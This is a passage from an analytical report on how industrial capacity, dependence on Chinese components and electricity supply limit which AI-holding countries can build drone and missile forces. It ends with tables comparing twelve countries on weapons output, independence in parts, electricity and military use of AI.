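Lost income would not deter China much from restricting drone exports, since they bring in only a few billion dollars a year. Controls on magnets are riskier because they also harm foreign carmakers and invite retaliation, such as Trump's threat in October 2025 of a 100 per cent tariff and a ban on exports of critical software to China. The controls also encourage other countries to find alternatives. The American government announced $7.6 billion of support for rare-earth projects between January 2025 and June 2026, compared with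 $1.8 billion from 2020 to 2024. These are good reasons for China to keep its restrictions limited in peacetime, but they would matter much less if China were at war.

A country with money, friendly neighbours and time could therefore probably keep getting parts, as Ukraine has. Getting parts would be much harder in a sudden war with China. Fighting in the Pacific could also interrupt shipments from Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, which make many of the best substitutes for Chinese batteries and chips.

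### How many countries could supply themselves

If trade in parts can be cut, the need for industry may leave fewer independent powers than "the United States, China and a few others". For cheap drones, China may currently be the only one. The United States got 71 per cent of its rare-earth imports from China between 2021 and 2024. According to UNIAN, an American military quadcopter can cost more than $15,000, at least three times as much as a similar Chinese one. UNIAN also reports that experts told the Wall Street Journal it could take a decade or more to build the industry needed to mass-produce motors and batteries.

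China is not fully independent either, because a few Western plants make specialised chips for more advanced drones. But a country can be dangerous even if it relies on imports. Russia and Ukraine each make millions of drones a year with imported parts, although China could make their war much more expensive for either of them.

The clearest test would be a full Chinese embargo on a country at war. If that country's drone output collapsed and stayed low for a year, the first view would be right about parts. If output recovered within a few months at a higher price, the second view would look much stronger.

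A smaller test has already begun with Russia's jet-powered Shahed drones. Russia launched 530 of them in August 2026, and Ukraine's prime minister said Russia could launch up to 6,500 in November. The drones use Chinese engines, which now require export licences. If launches fall sharply once Russia has used up its stock of engines, that would suggest China can withhold an important part when it wants to. If launches stay high, China may be granting the licences, so we would learn little about what it could do in a war of its own.

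A large supply chain without Chinese parts would be better evidence for the second view. Britain and Latvia lead a coalition that aims to provide Ukraine with a million drones. Tollast thinks this would be very difficult without Chinese parts. If the coalition did it without them, at a price Ukraine could afford and with magnets made from rare earths that China neither mined nor refined, a Chinese embargo would be much less of a threat.

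## How fast can a country build the industry it lacks?

A country that has AI but cannot rely on foreign suppliers can try to build its own factories. Its warning time is the period between seeing a war coming and having to fight it. If it can finish the factories within that time, its lack of industry only delays it in turning AI into military power. If the work takes longer than any likely warning, it will not gain that power in time for the war.

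The United States is a useful test because it has leading AI models and plenty of money but makes few small drones. Travis Metz, acting director of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, said the country was "starting from basically zero", AviationPros reported. American rules restrict Chinese parts in military drones, so the United States has a harder task than Ukraine, which used imported parts.

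### The Drone Dominance programme

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth launched the Drone Dominance programme in July 2025, with $1.1 billion to spend over two years and four main phases. Each phase begins with a competition called a Gauntlet, in which soldiers test the drones, and the companies with the best scores get the largest orders. The Pentagon plans to order 30,000 drones in the first phase and 150,000 in a later one, with the price per drone falling from $5,000 to about $3,000, according to the Department of War's *Drone Dominance Program Receives First Order, Gauntlet II Gets Underway*.

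The Shrike 10 Fiber, designed by Ukraine's SkyFall and its London partner Skycutter, won the first phase in March 2026 with 99.3 points out of 100, ahead of the runner-up's 87.5. A pilot controls the Shrike through an optical fibre up to 20 kilometres long, which jamming cannot affect (Tech Times, *Pentagon FPV Attack Drone Orders Hit 20,000, Trail 30,000 Target*, 2026).

Skycutter claimed in Axios' *U.K.-Ukraine duo beats Americans at their own drone game* (2026) that its partner SkyFall makes 123,000 drones a month. At that rate, SkyFall could fill the Pentagon's order for 2,560 drones in about 15 hours. Yet Skycutter was the last of the 11 winners to deliver, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Export hurdles and visa waits for Ukrainian companies*. The two companies had to redesign the drone without Chinese parts, and Ukrainian competitors also had to deal with export permits and weeks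 of shipping. The assembly capacity already existed, so the delay probably came from parts and paperwork.

### How many drones the Pentagon has ordered and received

Officials and analysts give different totals for the programme.

| Planned total | Who gave it | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| 340,000 | Pentagon request of December 2025, in the Kyiv Independent | Original aim |
| About 300,000 | CSIS, July 2026 | Drones with military units by the end of 2027 |
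| About 250,000 | Metz, in AviationPros, autumn 2026 | Purchases by the end of 2027 |
| More than 200,000 | Department of War, June 2026 | Drones with military units by 2027 |

How many drones the Pentagon can buy depends on how far the price falls. It bought 30,000 for about $150 million in the first phase and 60,000 for $300 million in the second, or about $5,000 each, according to Brest (2026), in *The US Military's $1 Billion Drone Plan to Take on China*. That would leave about $650 million for further purchases. To reach a total of 250,000, the Pentagon would have to buy another 160,000 at about $4,100 each. To reach 300,000, it would have to buy another 210,000 at about $3,100 each.

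Officials seem to have repeated a plan for 30,000 first-phase drones as if it were a fact. The programme's own tracker showed only 22,320 drones on order on 25 August, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners*. In June, Tech Times attributed a gap of 10,000 drones to one company that had not yet received a contract, but that probably doesn't explain the gap, because the largest first-phase contracts were for about 3,000 drones.

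Deliveries were late too. The companies were supposed to deliver half their drones within two and a half months and the rest within four and a half. After more than five months they had delivered 13,440, or 60 per cent of the orders on the tracker, and some of those had not yet been inspected.

Trent Emeneker, co-founder of a company that trains drone crews, said in Voice of America that the total was about 20,000 by 30 November. He compared this to one day's use in Ukraine, which is roughly right for both armies together, but the Ukrainian army alone takes closer to two days to use that many.

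If Emeneker's rounded figure is right, deliveries have stayed at roughly 2,000 a month since August. The Pentagon would need about 17,700 a month, almost nine times as many, to have all 250,000 drones by the end of 2027. It plans to hold the final Gauntlet in autumn 2027, so the last drones would probably arrive in 2028 even if every company delivered on time. The Pentagon could therefore meet Metz's goal for purchases but miss the goal for deliveries.

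Drone designs have improved much faster than deliveries. In the first Gauntlet, only 24 per cent of drones flew 10 kilometres, but six months later all 11 models in the long-distance test reached 15 kilometres (Harper, *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*, 2026).

American companies also make drones for other customers. For example, Teal Drones in Utah makes 2,000 FPV drones a month. But Emeneker estimates that Western countries other than Ukraine make fewer than 500,000 drones a year without Chinese supply chains, compared with about 20 million from the Chinese company DJI alone.

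### Why American drones cost more

A Ukrainian drone company told Steckler that it pays its average worker $500 a month, while a comparable American earns more than $5,000. But assembly takes little labour. If a worker needs five hours to assemble a drone and works 160 hours a month, the labour costs about $16 in Ukraine and $156 in the United States. The $140 difference accounts for only 3 per cent of the gap between a $400 Ukrainian drone and a $5,000 American one. Higher pay also makes American parts more expensive, so its full effect is larger.

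Parts matter more. The Marine Corps paid $17 million for about 8,000 drones from the Californian company Neros, or $2,125 each, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet Phase 1*. That is about five times the Ukrainian price. One manufacturer told Steckler that building with permitted components was "literally 100 times more expensive", which may be true of a few parts but not of whole drones.

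At $300 million for 60,000, the second-phase drones still average $5,000 each, although officials called them cheaper. Brest reports that these were the programme's first orders to exclude Chinese motors and battery packs, and that restriction may have cancelled out some savings.

The same rules help explain the late deliveries. *Inside Unmanned Systems* attributes them to an industry-wide shortage of permitted motors, batteries, chips, sensors and navigation systems. The Pentagon expected the shortage and hoped that large orders would persuade companies to make more parts. It is also lending $800 million to the drone maker Performance Drone Works for component production.

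Money and factory space seem less scarce. Between January 2025 and September 2026, investors put more than $60 billion into over 220 American companies that make drones and related technology. More than 80 companies announced new or larger factories, totalling nearly 1.5 million square metres.

The second phase will be a harder test because the drones must contain fewer Chinese parts and the order is twice as large. Neros must supply 14,000 drones, up from 2,400 in its original first-phase order, according to Military Times' *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon’s drone competition* (2026).

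### From contract to combat in under a year

The United States produced LUCAS, its copy of the Shahed, much faster than it usually produces new weapons. The manufacturer, SpektreWorks, won a $30 million contract in summer 2025. By 3 December a squadron was in the Middle East, according to Seapower Magazine's *DRPM-UxS Delivers Over 25,000 Autonomous and C-UAS Systems to CENTCOM AOR* (2026). DroneXL (2026) reported that American forces first used one-way attack drones in combat at the start of the war with Iran, about a week before 6 March.

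SpektreWorks may have had as few as 15 employees. It worked quickly partly because it could take apart an existing weapon that many armies had already seen in combat. Steckler considers LUCAS a success for small, specialised companies but says it is unclear how many units SpektreWorks can make.

The Pentagon delivered just over 1,300 one-way attack drones to its forces in the Middle East between January and early November 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *DRPM-UxS Fielded $782M in Drones, Counter-UAS to CENTCOM*. Russia launched more long-range drones and decoys than that in one week of November. A country can therefore put a simple long-range weapon into combat within a year and still be far from mass production.

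### Why missiles take years

CSIS found that seven important munitions used against Iran have manufacturing lead times, from order to finished weapon, of 25 to 51 months. Factories continue to deliver earlier orders during that time, but a government that orders more missiles on the first day of a war would wait two to four years for them.

The part that takes longest to make determines most of the wait for a weapon. Suppose a missile's guidance system takes 24 months and its rocket motor 18, and assembly and testing then take another six. Companies can make the two parts at the same time, so the missile takes 24 + 6 = 30 months. Making the motor twice as fast would save no time. Making the guidance system in 12 months would save only six months, because the motor would still take 18.

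Rocket motors are one of the main items in short supply. Workers have to cast the solid propellant, let it harden and inspect it for cracks. Two companies dominate the American industry: Northrop Grumman, which bought the motor maker Orbital ATK in 2018, and L3Harris, which bought Aerojet Rocketdyne in 2023. Newer companies are starting to add capacity. Anduril opened a plant in Mississippi in August 2025 and expects to be able to make up to 6,000 small motors a year by the end of 2026.

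*Explosives* also need specialised plants, and a new plant takes time to build because an accident could destroy it. Explosives are a smaller problem for drones at the scale the Pentagon is planning. If each drone carried one kilogram, 250,000 drones would need 250 tonnes of explosives, roughly the amount in 25,000 large artillery shells.

*Single suppliers* can delay a weapon even if their part is cheap. Austin Gray of Blue Water Autonomy, which builds uncrewed ships, told Steckler that only two or three companies in the world make certain electronic components for motors, and often none of them is American. Shipbuilders also compete for Caterpillar engines with AI data centres, which use the same engines in their generators. The AI boom can therefore make some military equipment harder to build.

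*Skilled workers* take time to train, and rushing their work can cause further delays. The contract for the THAAD missile defence system dates from 1992, and tests began in 1995. After years of failures, which Lockheed blamed on rushed development and poor quality control, the Army received its first system in 2008.

Unstable orders make companies reluctant to invest. A new factory may need a decade of sales to pay for itself, but Congress often passes temporary budgets that last a few months. The 2025 government shutdown delayed some defence contracts. According to *Industrial Age Capacity at Information Age Speed* (May, 2019), earlier budget cuts led many suppliers to rely on proven products instead of developing new ones.

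The Pentagon has begun to offer longer commitments, some of up to seven years. It wants to raise annual capacity for Patriot interceptors from about 600 to 2,000 by 2030, and for THAAD interceptors from 96 to 400. It also wants simpler missiles, including 10,000 cheap cruise missiles between 2027 and 2029. These might be quicker to make, but none of the low-cost replacements was in production as of July 2026.

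### What the United States did in the 1940s

The best-known example of a country rapidly building a war industry is the United States in the Second World War. William Knudsen, the former president of General Motors who helped direct the effort, said the country needed one year for tooling up and a second for production, after which it could "write its own ticket". Tooling up meant designing and installing the machines, moulds and assembly lines for each weapon, so factories made relatively few weapons in the first year.

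The United States had time for this because it began to rearm in 1940, more than a year before Pearl Harbor, while Britain and later the Soviet Union were fighting Germany. In the First World War, it started late and relied heavily on its allies for equipment. May doubts that a future enemy would allow so much time to prepare, and expects fighting to use up weapons faster than existing factories can replace them.

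The Defense Science Board's *21st Century Industrial Base for National Defense* (2025) says a war between major powers could last for years. In such a war, the United States might have to fight the first year with the weapons it already had, and new factories might become decisive only if it survived that year without a major defeat.

The United States is also no longer the largest manufacturer. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, puts China's manufacturing economy at more than 2.5 times America's after adjusting for lower Chinese prices. The Pentagon buys from more than 40,000 Chinese suppliers. In the 1940s the United States could ask its carmakers to produce tanks and aircraft. Today the largest civilian drone industry is in China, so American companies would have to build much of the drone parts industry before they could convert it to military production.

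However, FPV drones are so easy to assemble that setting up assembly may take less than Knudsen's first year. Setting up production of motors, batteries and the materials inside them would probably take more than a year.

### What AI has done to production speed so far

Published accounts of Drone Dominance, LUCAS and the missile programmes do not measure how much time AI has saved in design or manufacturing. In 2019, May assumed that AI and robots could run whole assembly lines in 2040, but he did not test this. The Pentagon buys many drones with AI guidance, which improves the weapon but does not necessarily make it faster to produce.

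Design can already be quick. Swarm Defense, an American company, built a prototype bomber drone in two and a half weeks for a competition in November 2026, according to Shephard's *Pentagon’s bomber UAV trials test how fast industry can respond*. It is not known whether AI helped. Even if AI could have cut that time to one day, it would have saved less than three weeks, while most first-phase winners were months late with drones they had already designed.

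AI might save more time by redesigning weapons around available parts. Suppose a drone maker has to wait six months for a particular chip. If AI helped its engineers adapt the drone to another chip in two weeks, and testing took another month, the company would save more than four months. This works only if the company can get enough of the other chip.

A good way to test whether AI speeds up production would be to compare the time from order to accepted delivery at similar factories making the same drone with and without AI. Counting designs or lines of code would miss the delays that have mattered most so far.

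### How much warning each weapon needs

Russia began its build-up near Ukraine in spring 2021, about ten months before the invasion. The table shows what a country starting with little industry might achieve in a similar period. The times needed to reach large output are rough estimates based on Ukraine's growth and American plans.

| Weapon | First useful deliveries | Large output |
|---|---|---|
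| FPV drones with Chinese parts | Within months | About 2 years for millions a year |
| FPV drones without Chinese motors and batteries | 6–12 months | Probably 5 years or more for millions a year |
| Long-range one-way drones | Under 1 year | Perhaps 2–3 years for thousands a month |
| Cheap cruise missiles | 1–2 years | About 3 years for thousands a year |
| Advanced missiles and interceptors | 2–4 years | 4–5 years to triple output |

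Ten months' warning could therefore be enough for denial against a weak opponent, or for a country that can import parts, but not for a new missile industry. The country would have to cover the gap with weapons it already had:

stock needed = (monthly use − existing monthly output) × months until new production arrives

By mid-July, American forces had fired about 1,700 Patriot interceptors against Iran's attacks, or roughly 380 a month, while Lockheed made about 52 a month. If new production took 36 months to arrive, the United States would need nearly 12,000 in stock to keep firing at that rate until then, more than four times the number of Patriot and THAAD interceptors it had in total when the war began.

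Stockpiles work less well for small drones. An army that used 9,000 a day and had to wait nine months for new production would need about 2.4 million in storage. Metz told Brest that drones should go straight to units because they quickly become outdated in warehouses. Working production lines and stocks of parts would be more useful than stockpiled drones.

### What to look for by 2028

The filter would look weaker if, by early 2028, the Pentagon had received 250,000 drones with no Chinese motors or batteries and its suppliers were still speeding up. If the 150,000 drones planned for a later phase were delivered in four and a half months, the rate would be about 33,000 a month, or 400,000 a year. US output would then have to double slightly more than four times to match the 7–8 million drones Bondar expects from Ukraine in 2026. Even if it grew as fast as Ukraine's, which has almost doubled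 each year since 2024, that would take about four more years.

SkyFoundry, a US Army project, aims to make and buy millions of drones within two to three years. If it succeeded without Chinese parts, it would show that a rich AI holder could build a large drone industry in less time than many wars last. That would be strong evidence against the idea that a lack of industry limits which AI holders gain military power.

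If deliveries were still near 2,000 a month in 2028 despite continued funding, or if the Pentagon could meet its goal only by allowing more Chinese parts, industrial capacity would look like a strong limit even on a country with leading AI. A failure after Congress had cut the money would be weaker evidence, because politics could explain it better than industry.

Patriot production is the easiest test of how fast missile output can grow. If it rises evenly from about 600 missiles in 2025 to 2,000 in 2030, Lockheed should make about 1,400 in 2028. Output close to that would suggest that steady orders can remove the bottleneck within a few years, though still too slowly for a war that began with ten months' warning.

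## How far does electricity limit military use of AI?

The industrial filter is a claim about energy as well as factories. An AI holder needs electricity to run its model in a data centre, make materials and parts such as steel, aluminium and battery cells, and assemble weapons. These uses need very different amounts of electricity, so a country could have plenty for its drone factories but far too little for its AI.

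A gigawatt (GW) measures how fast something uses or produces electricity, and a terawatt-hour (TWh) measures a total amount. One TWh is a billion kilowatt-hours (kWh), the unit on a household bill. A data centre that draws 1 GW all year uses 8.76 TWh, because a year has 8,760 hours.

### How much electricity the large powers have

China used about a third of the world's electricity in 2025, according to the energy think tank Ember's annual *Global Electricity Review 2026* (2026). Most of the figures in the table come from Ember. The United States total is Ember's figure as reported by Switchgear Magazine, and the figure for new American capacity comes from the US Energy Information Administration's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026). The totals for India and Russia are estimates based on Ember's growth figures.

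| Place | Electricity used in 2025 | Change from 2024 | New capacity in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 10,573 TWh | +503 TWh | 497 GW of solar and wind |
| United States | 4,536 TWh | +131 TWh | 53 GW of all types |
| European Union | 2,774 TWh | +13.5 TWh | About 80 GW of solar and wind |
| India | About 2,090 TWh | +49 TWh | About 48 GW of solar, wind and hydro |
| Russia | About 1,200 TWh | −17 TWh | No growth in solar or wind output |

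Evans and Nam (2026) point out in *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source* that China now generates more electricity than the United States, the EU and India combined. The increase in China's electricity use in 2025 alone would power 57 data centres of 1 GW each, compared with 15 for the American increase and only one or two for the European increase.

The capacity figures overstate how much new electricity is available. China had 1,200 GW of solar panels at the end of 2025, according to Carbon Brief's *China Briefing 5 February 2026* (2026), and they generated 1,175 TWh that year. That is about 1 TWh per gigawatt, or slightly more once we account for the many panels that began operating partway through the year. A 1 GW data centre running constantly would therefore need eight or nine gigawatts of solar panels, plus batteries for the night. American developers plan to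 add a record 86 GW in 2026, but 28 per cent of that is battery storage, which doesn't generate electricity.

### Using a model takes far less power than competing at the frontier

The world's data centres used 788 TWh in 2025, according to Energy Institute figures that Evans and Nam report. Another estimate is about 485 TWh. By either estimate, data centres use less than 3 per cent of the world's electricity, and AI accounts for only part of that.

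A military that only runs an existing model needs very little electricity. The open-weight model Kimi K3 runs on eight processors. If each draws 2 kilowatts, including cooling, the server draws 16 kilowatts, which a small diesel generator can supply. A thousand such servers would use about 0.14 TWh a year. Electricity is therefore a much weaker barrier than the price of the processors, even for an armed group.

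Training leading models, or running millions of copies of one, takes much more electricity. If it took 10 GW of data centres running all year, they would use 87.6 TWh. That is less than 1 per cent of China's electricity and about 2 per cent of America's, but 7 per cent of Russia's. A country that used only 100 TWh a year would have to give up nearly 90 per cent of it. Electricity could therefore keep most countries from developing the best models themselves, but not from using models that others have trained.

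### An upper limit for small drones

Measured figures for the energy that goes into an FPV drone are scarce, so it helps to start with a number that is almost certainly too high. Suppose each drone takes 1,000 kWh, including the electricity used to make its materials and parts. Ten million drones, as many as President Zelensky said Ukraine planned to make in 2026, would then need:

10,000,000 × 1,000 kWh = 10 TWh

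A 1 GW data centre uses almost 10 TWh of electricity a year. For China, 10 TWh is a thousandth of annual electricity use, and even for Russia it is less than 1 per cent of supply.

The price of a drone suggests the real figure is much lower. At 10 cents per kWh, 1,000 kWh would cost $100, a quarter of the price of a $400 drone. That price has to cover all the electricity the drone maker and its suppliers paid for, along with labour, materials and profit. If electricity makes up 5 per cent of the price, each drone takes about 200 kWh to make, and 10 million drones take 2 TWh.

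Battery cells are among the parts that take the most energy to make, but drone batteries are small. Ten million drones with 250 watt-hour batteries need 2.5 million kWh of battery capacity. If a factory uses 50 kWh of electricity for each kWh of capacity it makes, the batteries add only 0.125 TWh to the total.

The upper limit of 1,000 kWh per drone would matter more at the scale Feldmann and Keselman imagine. A billion drones a year would then take 1,000 TWh, nearly a tenth of China's electricity. At 200 kWh each, they would take 200 TWh, less than half of what China added in 2025.

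### Aircraft and ships

In *Life cycle assessment of an uncrewed military aircraft*, Newsham, Rekker and colleagues (2026) estimated the environmental impact of a larger drone, closer in size to a small fighter. They metered the energy used by the ovens that harden its carbon-fibre parts and the power used in the assembly plant. For most other parts, they relied on databases of typical industrial processes.

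Their figures imply that making one aircraft uses fossil fuels equivalent to about 20.7 tonnes of oil, or roughly 240,000 kWh. That total includes energy lost as waste heat in power stations, so the electricity used was well below 240,000 kWh. Final assembly accounted for only 14 per cent of the energy. Most of the rest went into materials and parts, especially carbon fibre and aluminium.

Newsham and colleagues consider a fleet of 180 aircraft. Making them would take about 0.04 TWh of energy, which a 1 GW data centre uses in less than two days. Boeing helped to fund the research and employs two of its four authors, so the company may have an interest in a low figure. But even if the true figure were ten times as high, the data centre would use that much energy in less than three weeks.

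Ships need more energy because they contain so much steel. Suppose making the steel and building the ship take 10,000 kWh per tonne. A 10,000-tonne warship would then need 0.1 TWh, and 100 of them would need 10 TWh, although no country builds nearly that many large warships in a year. Much of this energy would come from coal burned in blast furnaces rather than from the grid.

| Product | Energy needed to make it | Time in which a 1 GW data centre uses as much |
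|---|---|---|
| 10 million small drones at 1,000 kWh each | 10 TWh | 14 months |
| 10 million small drones at 200 kWh each | 2 TWh | 12 weeks |
| 180 uncrewed aircraft | 0.04 TWh | 2 days |
| 100 large warships | 10 TWh | 14 months |

Aluminium is the material whose production is most likely to be limited by electricity supply, because smelting one kilogram takes about 14 kWh. But weapons contain little aluminium compared with what industry uses. If each of 100,000 long-range drones contained 100 kilograms of aluminium, smelting it all would take about 0.14 TWh.

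### Shipyards and data centres want the same engines

AI and weapons production compete more directly for generating equipment than for electricity. Data-centre developers need reliable power quickly, and Heavyquip Magazine's *Caterpillar Is Finding Its Next Growth Engine Inside the AI Power Crunch* (2026) describes Caterpillar selling them engines and turbines. Shipbuilders want the same engines, as an executive at one shipbuilder told Steckler.

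One data centre can take up a large share of an engine factory's output. Full backup for a 1 GW site would require more than 330 diesel generators of 3 megawatts each. The same number of similar engines would be enough for 83 ships with four engines each. The data-centre developer is also likely to be a more attractive customer than a shipyard, because it orders hundreds of identical engines at once.

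This shortage may not last. Industrial Info Resources is tracking at least $1.4 billion of current and planned construction, driven mainly by demand from data centres, at American plants that make engines for uses other than cars. Some of these engines could also power ships or arms factories. In a war, the American government could require manufacturers to fill military orders first. Competition for engines therefore seems more likely to delay shipbuilding in peacetime than to limit it in a long war.

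### Ukraine's drone output grew while Russia bombed its grid

Ukraine is the best real test of how electricity shortages affect weapons production, because Russia has attacked its power stations for years. Ukraine's drone output still nearly doubled between 2024 and 2025.

Output might still have grown faster without the blackouts. Many Ukrainian factories also had spare capacity, because Ukraine lacked the money to order more drones. A factory with orders for less than half its capacity could lose power for several hours a day and still deliver on time.

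Ukraine's dependence on imports also protected it from the attacks. The parts that take the most energy to make (motors, magnets and chips) came largely from Chinese factories, which Russia did not attack. The work done in Ukraine was mostly assembly, and a workshop can run soldering irons and 3D printers on a generator.

A country that made all its own parts and materials would be much easier to hurt by cutting its electricity. An aluminium smelter can be seriously damaged if its power fails for more than a few hours, because the molten metal solidifies inside the equipment. Self-sufficiency would protect the country from an embargo but give an enemy with long-range missiles more targets worth hitting. To measure this risk, researchers would need to compare hours of lost power with monthly output at individual Ukrainian plants, especially those that make motors and explosives.

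### The Gulf states have energy but little arms industry

If energy were the main limit on turning AI into military power, the Gulf states would be well placed to become military powers. Ember estimates that the liquefied natural gas exported through the Strait of Hormuz in 2025 could generate about 550 TWh of electricity. Nearly all of the gas came from Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. This electricity could run more than 60 data centres of 1 GW each for a year, or make 550 million drones at the upper limit of 1,000 kWh each.

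The Gulf states have used cheap energy to build industries. Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates have some of the world's largest aluminium smelters, and Saudi Arabia and the Emirates are building big data centres with imported American processors. Yet the Gulf states buy most of their advanced weapons abroad. Cheap energy has helped them with materials and computing, but it has not given them engine makers, missile plants or large numbers of experienced weapons engineers.

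Their computing is also less secure than their energy. The United States controls exports of the most advanced processors and could refuse to sell more. The processors already installed would keep working, but they could be attacked. A large data centre is easy to find, and Iran aimed hundreds of drones at the Emirates in the first days of the 2026 war.

The war also interrupted the Gulf's gas exports, which temporarily cut the world's liquefied gas supply by nearly 20 per cent, according to the International Energy Agency's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* (2026). The exporters lost income, but gas that cannot leave the Gulf can still fuel power stations there.

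Existing industry would look much less important to military power if a Gulf state used AI and cheap electricity to go from importing drones to making hundreds of thousands a year, including the motors and batteries, within two or three years. Only assembling drones from Chinese parts would not show this, because Ukraine has already done that without cheap energy.

### When electricity would become a tighter limit

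Countries that import their fuel are most at risk in a long war. Japan gets 67 per cent of its electricity from fossil fuels and imports almost all of its coal and gas. When the Hormuz crisis pushed up gas prices, average wholesale electricity prices in Japan and the EU rose by more than 30 per cent in a year. A rise of that size would add only about $6 to the cost of a drone that took 200 kWh to make. A blockade that stopped all fuel imports would be far more serious, because Japan would have to choose between supplying homes, data centres and factories. Bangladesh and Pakistan, which are poorer, had to cut their electricity use during the crisis even though fuel was still available at a higher price.

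New weapons could also raise demand for electricity near the front. Lasers like those in Feldmann and Keselman's example would use little electricity over a year if they fired only during attacks, but they would draw so much power at once that an army would have to bring and protect large generators or batteries.

The largest change would come from the industrial explosion in the fourth view, in which electricity supply takes about four years to double and holds back the rest of the economy. Until then, a country that wants drones is likely to run short of motors, explosives or trained crews long before electricity, though one that wants to train its own frontier models may run short of electricity first.

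## Which countries pass, and for which military task?

Most countries that already make weapons in useful numbers could probably use AI for denial, and many could also punish a distant rival. Only the United States and China have a realistic chance of defeating another major power, and neither could be sure of succeeding. These judgements come from comparing twelve countries and groups of countries, several of which have done little or no fighting in the wars in Ukraine and Iran.

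### Turkey, Israel and India

Turkey has become a major arms exporter without a leading AI model of its own. Its defence and aerospace exports rose 48 per cent to $10.05 billion in 2025 and reached $9.3 billion in the first 11 months of 2026, according to WAM's *Türkiye's defence, aerospace exports jump 25% to $9.3bn in January-November* (2026). The drone maker Baykar says it accounted for $2.2 billion of the 2025 total, according to Daily Sabah's *Türkiye's Baykar maintains leadership in global UCAV exports* (2026). Baykar has signed export contracts with 36 countries for the TB-2 and with 16 for the larger Akinci.

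Turkey can make far fewer cheap drones than Ukraine. Daily Sabah's *Türkiye ramps up drone output amid defense industry growth* puts Turkish capacity in the hundreds of thousands, while Ukraine can make more than 8 million FPV drones a year. Turkish drones have fought in several wars, but the autonomous swarms that Baykar (2026) announced in October flew in an exercise, which is much easier than combat.

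Israel has a smaller economy but more experience of using AI in war. Its forces used software to help choose targets in Gaza. Israel makes its own drones, missiles and interceptors, but it flies American combat aircraft and would need American supplies in a long war.

India makes missiles, shells and warships and is also one of the world's largest arms importers. It used loitering munitions against Pakistan in May 2025. The fighting lasted only four days, so it is weak evidence of how long India could keep its forces supplied.

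### South Korea and Japan

South Korea makes its own tanks, howitzers, shells, missiles and warships, and Poland has ordered large numbers of its tanks and howitzers since 2022. The threat of a land war with North Korea has given South Korea a reason to keep these production lines open. Japan is stronger in goods that other factories need, such as machine tools, carbon fibre and sensors. Its arms industry is fairly small because for decades it could sell to almost nobody except Japan's own forces.

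South Korea and Japan both build many ships. Revels and Uribe wrote for the Modern War Institute that China accounts for 53 per cent of world shipbuilding and the United States for 0.1 per cent, and that South Korea and Japan together can rival China. That is slightly generous, because even if they built every ship that China doesn't, their share would be only 47 per cent. Revels and Uribe also warn that America's allies in the region lack a strong drone industry.

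### Europe and the Gulf states

European governments have promised enough money for a much larger arms industry. NATO members agreed in June 2025 to aim to spend 5 per cent of GDP, with 3.5 per cent for defence and the rest for broader security. But EU countries make less than 20 per cent of their defence purchases jointly, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank, and Europe builds more than five types of weapon for every American one. If five countries each order 200 howitzers of a different model, five factories each need their own tools and spare parts to make what one factory could have made.

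Europe also relies on outside help. About half of European NATO members' equipment spending now goes to the United States, up from a quarter before 2022. Kancs (2026), in *Geoeconomic Stress and European Defence Readiness*, scored 28 of these countries on their ability to replace and maintain weapons. The average score fell by about a fifth, from 0.610 to 0.491, under a combination of shocks such as broken supply chains and less support from allies. The scores do not measure how well the countries would fight.

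The Gulf states have energy and money but import most of their advanced weapons. When Iran attacked the region with drones in 2026, Ukraine sent interceptors and pilots to help, according to CBS News' *Ukraine ready to sign landmark drone defense deal with U.S., sources say*.

### How the twelve compare

The marks have the following meanings.

| Requirement | Strong | Partial | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|
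| Weapons output | Could supply most of a long, large war | Makes some weapons in useful numbers | Imports most of its weapons |
| Independence in parts | Could keep producing without foreign parts | Production would slow and cost more | Production would fall sharply |
| Electricity | Plenty, mostly from its own fuel | Imports much of its fuel, or has a small or unreliable grid | Severe shortages |
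| Access to strong AI | Develops leading models | Can run good models, mostly from elsewhere | Struggles to get enough chips |
| Combat use of AI | Regular use in a major war | Limited use | Little or none |

The next table covers industry and energy. "Judgement" in the last column means at least one mark in the row is based on general knowledge of the country instead of a named source.

| Country | Weapons output | Independence in parts | Electricity | Main sources |
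|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Strong: aircraft and missiles, but few small drones | Partial: needs Chinese rare earths | Strong: second-largest supply | CSIS, Tollast, Ember |
| China | Strong: largest manufacturer | Strong: makes nearly all drone parts | Strong: a third of world use | Hoover Institution, Tollast, Ember |
| Russia | Strong: millions of drones, plus missiles and shells | Weak: Chinese electronics | Strong: own fuel | AviationPros, CEPA, Ember |
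| Ukraine | Partial: millions of drones, few missiles | Weak: Chinese parts and materials | Weak: grid under attack | Voice of America, Snake Island Institute |
| Iran | Partial: drones and ballistic missiles | Weak: probably relies on China | Partial: own gas, but power cuts | Horowitz and Kahn, judgement |
| Israel | Partial: missiles and drones, but American aircraft | Partial: American parts | Partial: own gas, small grid | Judgement |
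| Turkey | Partial: many drones, fewer missiles | Partial: some foreign engines and chips | Partial: imports gas | Daily Sabah, judgement |
| South Korea | Strong: shells, tanks, missiles and ships | Partial: own batteries, Chinese magnets | Partial: imports fuel | Tollast, judgement |
| Japan | Partial: ships, but few missiles | Partial: own magnets, imported rare earths | Partial: imports fuel | Tollast, Ember, judgement |
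| India | Partial: missiles and shells, but many imports | Partial: foreign engines and electronics | Strong: large supply, own coal | Ember, judgement |
| Larger European states | Partial: many types in small numbers | Partial: Chinese magnets, American systems | Partial: imports gas | CEPA, Tollast, judgement |
| Gulf states | Weak: import advanced weapons | Weak: few parts makers | Strong: own gas | Ember, judgement |

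The marks for AI and combat are less certain, because armed forces keep much of this secret.

| Country | Access to strong AI | Combat use of AI | Main sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Strong: leading closed models | Strong: Maven in the war with Iran | Epoch AI, Steckler |
| China | Strong: leading open-weight models | Weak: no major war since 1979 | Raschka, judgement |
| Russia | Partial: open models, smuggled chips | Partial: AI processors in some drones | Tollast, judgement |
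| Ukraine | Partial: open and American models | Strong: guidance on many drones | Steckler |
| Iran | Weak: sanctions limit chips | Weak: many drones, little sign of AI | Judgement |
| Israel | Partial: American models, own engineers | Strong: target selection in Gaza | Judgement |
| Turkey | Partial: open models | Partial: swarms only in exercises | Baykar, judgement |
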